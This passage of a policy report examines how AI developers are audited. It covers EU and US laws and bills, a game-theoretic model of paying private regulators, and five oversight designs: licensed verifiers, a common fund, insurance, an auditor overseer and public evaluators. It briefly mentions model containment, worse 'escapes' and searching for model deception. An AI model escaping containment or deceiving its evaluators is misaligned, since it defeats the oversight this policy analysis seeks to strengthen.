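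For each duty, the auditor gives a conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. Several of the first reports, published in late 2024, gave platforms a negative overall opinion. Auditors can therefore reach negative conclusions about the companies that pay them, at least when those companies have to buy the audit and publish it.

The overall audit opinions are a poor way to compare platforms because one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. A platform that failed one minor duty gets the same overall opinion as one that failed ten important ones. The conclusions on individual duties are more useful, but some duties are vague. An auditor can easily check whether a platform keeps a public archive of advertisements, but it is much harder to decide whether its measures against a risk are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and two competent auditors could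 apply different tests. Platforms can also remove confidential material from the published report, though the Commission receives the full version.

The Commission can check the auditors' conclusions because it investigates platforms itself and can demand information from the auditors. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, a deficient advertising archive and barriers to outside research. The audits did not prompt this case, which the Commission opened almost a year before the first audit reports appeared. But outsiders can compare the Commission's findings with an auditor's, much as they can compare port inspections with ship certificates.

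### Newer laws and bills

Most of the newer schemes rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs).

| Law or bill | Who audits | Who pays | Start | Penalty for having no audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | An independent auditor the employer chooses | The employer | July 2023 | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day |
| EU, Digital Services Act | An independent auditor the platform chooses | The platform | August 2023 | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
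| EU, AI Act and its code of practice | Qualified outside evaluators, for developers that sign the code | Not fixed | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, if the developer also breaks the act |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors that the state designates or registers | The assessed company may pay | SB 813 from January 2027, with rules due by January 2028 | None under SB 813 |
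| Connecticut, IVO pilot | Up to five approved IVOs | Typically the developer | Law enacted in May 2026 | No certificate to cite in court |
| US, FRONTIER Act | Licensed IVOs | Typically the developer | A bill, introduced in July 2026 | None while it is a bill |

The EU's AI Act makes developers of the most powerful general-purpose models evaluate them for serious risks, but doesn't require outside evaluators. Developers that sign the voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, promise to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta refused. The Commission can also appoint its own experts to evaluate a model, so it could do something like Gujarat's backchecks.

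California's SB 813 changed so much in the legislature that descriptions of it often conflict. An early version would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an approved private body. Weil (2026) wrote in July, in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, that this proposal had failed. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a later version that would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards for AI systems. The legislature dropped both ideas and passed a more modest bill on 30 August 2026, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September.

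The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any developer to hire an IVO or have an audit. Senator Jerry McNerney's office, which promoted the bill, calls it a voluntary framework. A state agency must decide by January 2028 how auditors can qualify as IVOs and when they should lose that status. An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The act requires the agency to consider conflicts of interest but, unlike the European rules for platforms, doesn't limit how long an auditor can serve or specifically ban it from selling the client other services.

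An audit under SB 813 gives a developer little legal benefit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This reduces the risk, identified by Opp and colleagues, that companies will buy a certificate only for its legal benefit, but it also gives developers less reason to buy one. Most of the demand would have to come from customers, insurers or a later law.

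SB 813 also does little to show whether an IVO's work is accurate. IVOs must report every year on their methods, funding and governance, but the act doesn't make them publish their findings. The agency can plan to suspend an IVO for misrepresentations in its audit reports, among other failings, but the act doesn't require a second inspection that would expose those misrepresentations.

Newsom signed AB 1405 at the same time. The law creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that he also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether California should define an adequate audit and require embedded evaluators at the companies with the most powerful systems. Requiring embedded evaluators would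 go well beyond anything in SB 813.

Connecticut offers developers slightly more. Weil writes that certification by a state-approved independent verification organization (IVO) would help a company in court but would not fully protect it from liability.

The federal FRONTIER Act would go furthest, by requiring the largest developers to retain a licensed IVO that audits how they manage risk and reports to federal overseers. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) support the bill partly because it would create a market, drawing engineers and auditors into a field that now depends on invitations and donations. Both have a stake in the idea, since Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a group that promotes IVO laws, and Gillian Hadfield helped develop the theory behind them. According to Weil, developers would typically choose and pay their IVOs under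 these schemes, so the IVOs would have the same conflict of interest as bond raters.

Congress could also limit what states do. An earlier draft of the federal legislation, the Great American AI Act, would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, according to Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026). A similar clause in the final law might not affect a voluntary register like California's, but it could block a state from putting evaluators inside developers.

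### Minimal compliance and the power to withdraw

Some supporters of outside evaluations worry that requiring them by law will make them worse. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. He added that this makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes.

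New York's experience partly supports his view. Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit covered only sex and race, the categories the law named, although employers can also discriminate by age or disability. But the law also prompted some work it did not require. Wright and colleagues' first search, a month after the law took effect, found 19 audit reports, five of them from software vendors that were not required to publish any. Some auditors also used the required audit to interest clients in broader reforms.

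Supporters of mandatory audits usually reply that a company can end a voluntary audit when the findings become damaging. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on both of the state's new laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". She believes strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing their models just for show. Freedman and Hadfield similarly say the public knows about the 2026 break-ins only because the companies involved chose to disclose them. That describes Anthropic's case better than OpenAI's, because Hugging Face had already made its own breach public.

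Companies can also stop complying with an audit law if nobody monitors them. One New York employer took down an audit that had shown low ratios in two categories. Wright and colleagues could not find out why, and the employer may have stopped using the software. Other employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, overwriting it. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that the enforcing agency collect every audit and keep it public, so that bad results stay available even if an employer removes them.

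AI developers would find it harder to skip a required audit unnoticed than New York's employers did. Few companies build the most powerful models, so a regulator could name each of them, as the European Commission does with platforms, and notice when an audit is missing. The companies could still dispute which models a law covers, particularly those they use only internally.

Minimal compliance is less of a problem when the law requires a lot. Most of the factories in Gujarat probably wanted to do only what the rules required, but their audits became much more accurate once the rules included backchecks and randomly assigned auditors.

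## Proposals for keeping AI auditors accurate and solvent

A legal duty to buy audits gives auditors customers, but New York's audits of hiring software show that such a duty doesn't ensure anyone checks the auditors' work. Researchers and policy groups have proposed five main designs for AI auditing, which differ mostly in who hires the auditor and who pays for its mistakes.

### Competing licensed verifiers

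In Clark and Hadfield's plan for regulatory markets, a government sets the outcomes that AI developers must achieve, and private regulators work out how to achieve them. Developers must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. The government licenses the regulators and oversees the market.

Competition is supposed to draw money and talent into inventing better oversight. Clark and Hadfield point out that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes two problems the plan would address. One is a "technical deficit", meaning that legislatures struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly. The other is a "democratic deficit", which arises if industry writes the technical standards instead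 and private companies end up making value judgements that belong to accountable public bodies.

Fathom's plan for independent verification organisations (IVOs) has a similar structure but is voluntary for developers. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says that developers who take part will earn a trusted signal and "legal clarity". Philanthropists fund Fathom, which takes no donations from corporations. Fathom (2026) reports that Virginia's legislature voted 84–14 and 40–0 for a law directing a state commission to study the idea.

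The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, predicts that IVOs will meet the government's minimum rules and otherwise compete on speed and cost. If one licensed verifier needs 20 working days to examine a model, another needs five, and both certificates have the same legal effect, a developer in a hurry will choose the faster one. Scholl adds that some customers may prefer a developer with a lenient verifier, because they want new features and don't bear the full risk. He also notes that Fathom's plan drops an important part of Hadfield and Clark's, which would let a private regulator penalise a developer without losing its own fees.

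Supporters reply that the government can revoke a lenient verifier's licence. Weil answers that a government with enough expertise to judge the verifiers would need them much less. He is right that the government would need experts as good as the verifiers' own, but it would need fewer of them, because repeating one audit in five takes much less work than doing all five. The government could also leave inventing new tests to the verifiers.

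Random assignment would stop developers from choosing the fastest or most lenient verifier, but Scholl argues that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. That is true if every verifier gets the same amount of work regardless of quality, but a public body could give more assignments to verifiers whose findings hold up when someone else repeats the audit. Verifiers would still compete, but for that body's approval. Gujarat's accuracy bonus worked in much the same way.

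The evidence gives little support to the version in which developers choose freely among certifiers and all certificates carry the same legal weight. Bond ratings probably became less accurate as Fitch competed for issuers' fees, though researchers dispute this. Even the plan's supporters don't expect competition to be enough. In *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman accept that government can do some things private governance cannot.

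### How to pay a private regulator

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to study how a government should reward private regulators. The government sets the payment rule, and each of 50 regulators decides whether to invest in good testing. In the main example, a careful regulator, meaning one that invests, catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a lax one never does. The model's 50 AI companies see which kind of regulator they face, then race in pairs to develop a new AI system. A company can always work safely, never work safely, or work safely only when its regulator is careful.

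Companies in the race have an incentive to cut corners on safety. A win at safe speed is worth 100 per unit of time, and safety work costs 1. Two safe companies are equally likely to win, so each expects 50 − 1 = 49. An unsafe company works 1.5 times as fast but has a 60% chance of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Against a safe competitor and a lax regulator, it expects 0.4 × 1.5 × 100 = 60. Each company therefore does better by cutting corners, but if both do, each expects only 30.

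A careful regulator changes that choice. It slows any unsafe company it catches to half the safe speed, which leaves the company a one-in-three chance of winning. Cutting corners against a safe competitor now brings 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 33.3, or about 44, which is less than the 49 from working safely.

The remaining problem is getting regulators to be careful, which costs them 1 more than being lax. Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay them 1.2. Under a "bounty" rule, a regulator receives the money only for catching unsafe behaviour. Under a "vigilant" rule, it receives the money by default, but the government takes it back if the regulator missed unsafe behaviour. These are the regulators' profits in the main example:

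| What companies do | Bounty, careful regulator | Bounty, lax regulator | Vigilant, careful regulator | Vigilant, lax regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always work safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never work safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Work safely only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty rule, a lax regulator does better than a careful one whatever the companies do. A careful regulator deters unsafe behaviour, so it has nothing to catch and earns no bounty. The vigilant rule makes carefulness more profitable in the last row, where it matters most because those companies are safe only when the regulator is careful.

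Bova and colleagues assume that companies and regulators gradually copy their more successful peers. In the long run, the bounty rule has almost no effect, while the vigilant rule makes many regulators careful and deters much of the unsafe behaviour. But once companies are in the habit of working safely, a lax regulator earns 1.2 and a careful one only 0.2, so regulators become complacent and unsafe behaviour can return.

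If companies respond to the regulator's quality, the vigilant payment g has to satisfy

g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²)

where r_l and r_h are the profits of a lax and a careful regulator before the payment, and p_l is the chance that a lax regulator catches an unsafe company. In the main example, the payment must exceed 1. Bova and colleagues expect developers to pay more to regulators who they think will judge them favourably. That is Scholl's objection in another form, and it would widen the gap between r_l and r_h. If lax regulators earned 5 more than careful ones, the government would have to pay more than 5.

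The rule also requires the government to find out when a regulator has missed something. A small extension of the model, which is not in the paper, shows how much this matters. Suppose the government discovers only a fraction m of the misses. If a lax regulator catches nothing, the payment has to exceed

(r_l − r_h) / m

If the government discovers only one in ten of an auditor's misses, it must pay ten times the extra cost of being careful. For a danger that may not appear for decades, the chance of discovering a miss is close to zero, so no realistic payment is large enough.

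Bova and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model collusion between companies and regulators. The 50 companies in their model also learn by imitation, whereas the few companies that build frontier models are probably more calculating. The model is therefore better evidence against paying only for discovered faults than it is for any particular fee. A similar problem could arise without government money if a verifier won new work mainly by exposing developers' faults. The verifier would have a reason to exaggerate those faults and would lose business once developers improved.

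### A common fund that chooses the auditor

Koivula and Tlaie want leading AI companies to pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company spending $19 billion to $100 billion would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, which they say is close to what large American companies pay for financial audits. Philanthropists could also contribute.

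An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would decide who qualifies as an assessor and which methods are acceptable. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period and have a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. An outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, initially managed the Forum's existing AI Safety Fund.

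If government or a pooled fund paid assessors, no single developer could reward or punish them through fees. Anthropic called for such funding in its June 2026 policy proposals, which are quoted in an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

The main weakness is that developers would still collectively pay their assessors. Although they compete, all of them might prefer lenient assessors. A company that disliked its assessor could also threaten to leave the fund, which would be hard to ignore if that company supplied a third of the money. Koivula and Tlaie propose a rate but no authority that could raise it or force a company to pay. They also don't say how seats on the nonprofit's board would be divided, which could matter as much as the rate.

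A law could fix most of this by making the levy compulsory and giving the fund's board members fixed terms. A levy on public companies already pays for audit inspections in the United States. A charge on all spending on computing power would be harder to avoid than one on capital spending, because a developer that rents its computers from a cloud company has little capital spending of its own.

Of the five designs, this one has the best experimental support, from the Gujarat trial, although the trial could not separate the effect of pooled payment from the rest of the reform. A voluntary fund would also lack the regulator's power to make companies admit an auditor. Koivula and Tlaie say that assessors need sufficient access and that the fund should penalise companies that retaliate, but a voluntary fund would have few penalties to impose.

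### Insurers as verifiers

Weil would replace the IVO with an insurer. Each developer would have to carry liability insurance, and the insurer would assess the developer's safety itself or hire an evaluator to do it. The insurer would lose money on claims if it underestimated the risk, and lose the client to a cheaper competitor if it overestimated it. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, tasks that require less knowledge of AI than judging models does.

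Weil also argues that someone other than the buyers must stand to lose money, because much of the harm from AI would fall on outsiders. He distinguishes this from the case of Underwriters Laboratories, which some people cite as proof that manufacturers can safely pay their own certifiers. Toaster buyers want a serious test because a toaster might burn them.

Insurers have little history to use in pricing AI risk, but they have covered new technologies before, including the first satellites. Weil suggests basing premiums on the computing power used in training, the results of safety evaluations and how widely the developer deploys its systems. Insurers could charge more for systems that are hard to evaluate, which would give developers a reason to be open. Policies would last a year and cover the whole company. A large new training run, or a decision to let anyone download a model, would trigger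 a new assessment.

#### What insurers cover now

AI insurance already exists on a smaller scale. According to Weil, the reinsurer Munich Re has covered the performance of AI models since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies against losses from chatbot errors. Some cyber insurers cover fraud that uses faked voices or video and security failures caused by AI.

Other insurers are trying to avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims, though AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle such requests quickly, whichever way they decide. They also want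 governments that buy AI systems to require frontier developers to have explicit cover for AI risks.

Some specialist insurers require an assessment before they cover an AI system. Armilla, which sells cover backed by Lloyd's underwriters, tests a model before insuring it and pays for certain claims if the model later performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links its cover for AI agents to certification against its own standard, AIUC-1. These policies mostly protect businesses that sell or use AI products. The policies show that insurers can create demand for AI testing, but not that insurers can price the danger from a frontier developer's most capable models.

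#### Catastrophes too large to insure

Weil concedes that premiums are unlikely to reflect extreme, very unlikely catastrophes. An insurer cannot lose more than it has, so it has no more at stake in losses beyond that amount than a paid auditor does. He cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and says no private pool of capital could cover a loss of that size.

Suppose an insurer has $5 billion, and its client has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. But the insurer can lose only its $5 billion, so its expected loss is $5 million a year. A premium that covered this loss would equal 0.5% of the expected damage. The same insurer would expect to lose $10 million a year from a 1% annual chance of $1 billion in damage, so it would press its client harder to prevent the smaller disaster.

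Weil proposes several additions for this reason. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. Every frontier developer could owe a share of the cost if any one of them caused a catastrophe, as American nuclear operators do under the Price-Anderson Act. This would give developers a reason to care about their competitors' safety. The government could share very large losses, as it does for terrorism losses, and courts could impose heavy damages after near misses.

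He also argues that largely the same precautions, such as protecting models from theft and containing them during tests, guard against both ordinary and extreme losses. The Hugging Face attack supports this to some extent, since better containment would have prevented an insurable loss and would also help against worse escapes. But some measures matter only for the worst cases. An insurer might not pay to look for deception that would do no damage until models were much more capable.

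The historical evidence for compulsory insurance is mixed. Insurers helped make boilers, buildings and ships safer, but AIG badly misjudged mortgage losses that came all at once. Weil himself concludes that insurers must not only bear the risk but also hold adequate capital and write policies that leave part of the loss with the client. If courts don't make a developer pay for a harm, its liability insurer won't pay either and has no reason to prevent it.

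### An auditor of the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want an independent nonprofit, modelled on the US board that inspects company auditors, to oversee AI auditors. It would write standards for the government to approve, and it could accredit auditors, fine them and revoke their accreditation. As a private body, it could pay more than the government does, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff.

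The overseer could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. This would resemble a backcheck in Gujarat but cover the whole examination rather than a single reading. The overseer could also give several auditors the same evidence and see whether they reached similar conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker showing each developer's policies, lead auditor and latest audit conclusions, which would make a missing audit easier to notice.

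Reinspection would work well alongside the power to put an auditor out of business. If an overseer repeated one audit in five and caught half of the false reports it rechecked, each false report would have a 10% chance of exposure, just enough to keep an auditor with five clients honest in the earlier example. That threshold assumes that an exposed auditor loses every client, which would happen if it lost its accreditation and developers could not use unaccredited auditors.

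An overseer may hesitate to ban an auditor when there are few others, as the KPMG case suggests. Scholl notes that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX faced a fine of just $745,000. If an AI overseer banned one of three competent auditors, some developers could be left without one. Its threats would be more believable if it could ban individual staff, withhold fees or suspend an auditor from one kind of work.

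Expertise would also be scarce. According to the Assembly committee, the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the standards commission in SB 813, arguing that no seven people could know enough about every industry. The legislature later dropped the commission from the bill. An overseer could hire specialists for each inspection, as Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to do. But those specialists may have worked for the auditor or the developer, or may hope to, so the overseer would need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

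To prevent capture, Brundage and colleagues would fund the overseer from several sources and put people from outside the AI and auditing industries on its board. Several governments could appoint and remove board members, so that no single government could control the overseer. This might protect it from a hostile government, though governments that disagreed about AI could block one another's appointments.

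There is good evidence that reinspection improves measurements. The evidence is weaker for broad judgements, because two auditors can agree and still be wrong, especially if they learned the same methods from the same people. Inspection also doesn't guarantee careful work, as the high rate of faults in American company audits shows. For AI, an overseer could check whether an auditor had tested the right model, kept proper records and reported unfavourable results, but not whether a forecast of catastrophe was correct.

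### Public evaluators

A government can also examine models itself. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has much less.

A public evaluator doesn't need fees or donations, and it can use secret intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks that a private auditor may never see. It can also keep working on a risk that no customer would pay to examine. Stein and colleagues found that governments do more of the checking in other industries with similar risks, but that does not show that public auditors are more accurate.

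Tax funding exposes evaluators to political risk. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The same announcement included an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services, so the government was seeking a developer's help while its institute tested that developer's models. Four months later, the Trump administration renamed the American institute and gave it a mission that included opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. These changes show that a new government or minister can quickly change what an evaluator looks for, though they don't show that officials altered a test result.

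A law could give the evaluator a fixed budget for several years, a director whom ministers could not easily dismiss and a duty to publish. It would also need to include a right of access to unreleased models. The British institute is publicly funded, but it tests these models with the developers' agreement and so still depends on them for future access.

Comparing results across countries could expose some errors. Brundage and colleagues describe a joint exercise on testing AI agents, announced in July 2025, involving Britain, Japan, Kenya, the European Commission and several others. If national institutes tested the same model separately before comparing results, an institute under political pressure would find it harder to hide a result. But governments publish few of their AI assessments, and even the British institute, which publishes more than most, releases only part of its work.

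Bova and colleagues also modelled a government that regulates companies directly. Assuming it was as good at detection as a careful private regulator, the government deterred all unsafe behaviour when society wanted companies to be safe. But because it never became lax, it also slowed companies down in many cases where society preferred faster progress. They therefore prefer a regulatory market when the level of risk is uncertain. They find that excessive regulation matters much less if AI could do great harm to outsiders, which reduces the market's advantage.

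### Comparing the designs

| Design | Who loses money if the score is wrong | Who can detect the error | Where steady income comes from | What happens with very rare disasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing licensed verifiers | The verifier, if it loses its licence | The licensing agency, if it has enough experts | Developers' fees | The verifier may collect fees for decades before anyone can prove it wrong |
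| Common fund | The assessor, if the fund stops giving it work | The fund, if it pays for repeat assessments | A levy on developers | Assessors can report bad news safely, but nobody can score their forecasts |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, up to its policy limit | The insurer, when claims arrive | Premiums | Damage exceeds the insurer's capital, so the premium leaves most of it out |
| Auditor of the auditors | The auditor, through fines or lost accreditation | The overseer, by having a second auditor repeat the work | Several funders for the overseer, but auditors still need their own income | The overseer can catch careless work, but may share the auditors' blind spots |
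| Public evaluator | Taxpayers, while the officials responsible may lose nothing | Legislators or other countries' institutes, if they can see the evidence | The government's budget | The evaluator can study the danger without a paying customer, but cannot prove its forecast right |

Insurance is the only design in which the evaluator automatically loses money when it is wrong. The others rely on somebody noticing the error and deciding to act. But the automatic penalty is weakest for the largest disasters, which customers also have the least reason to pay anyone to examine. Public evaluators and a common fund suit those risks better because neither needs a customer who expects to benefit. This removes a reason to ignore the danger, but neither design tests whether the evaluator has judged the danger correctly.

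### Which designs fit together

Any of the other proposals could include an overseer, and a common fund would make the overseer's work easier. The fund could draw an assessor at random from a list of accredited organisations and pay it a flat fee. It could hold back part of the fee and release it later unless a repeat audit found that the assessor had missed a serious problem, which is close to the vigilant rule. If holding back the money would bankrupt small assessors, the fund could spread the withheld amount over several audits.

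The cost looks manageable. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the lower of Koivula and Tlaie's two amounts, the fund would receive $50 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate a minimum of roughly $1 million per audit for their second assurance level. At that price, auditing each developer twice a year and repeating every audit once would cost $20 million in total. The remaining $30 million could pay for the overseer and for research into better tests. Recruiting enough qualified people for 20 audits a year would probably be harder than raising the money.

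Insurers could provide a second judgement by reading the fund's reports and also hiring their own evaluators, much as Egan-Jones gave investors a second opinion on S&P's ratings. A public evaluator could do the most sensitive tests and repeat some private audits. The same body should not also run the overseer, because it would then be inspecting its own work.

Other combinations conflict. A certificate that shields a developer from lawsuits would remove the liability that gives insurers a reason to be careful, so lawmakers would have to choose between a broad shield and Weil's plan. Developers couldn't choose their verifiers if verifiers were assigned at random, though verifiers could still compete for accreditation and a larger share of the work.

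All five designs need access that the developer cannot withdraw. The Assembly committee describes two measures that address auditors' access. The draft Great American AI Act would have required large developers to give licensed IVOs prompt access to unredacted documents, staff and records. A bill that the Illinois legislature passed in 2026 would require frontier developers with revenue above $500 million to undergo yearly outside audits and give auditors the material they reasonably need.

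Developers could start a common fund and pay for repeat audits without waiting for a law. Brundage and colleagues also want companies, insurers and donors to pay for regular public reports on audit quality, including whether different auditors reach the same conclusions from the same evidence. Only governments can require insurance, stop developers from leaving the fund or force them to admit auditors they dislike.
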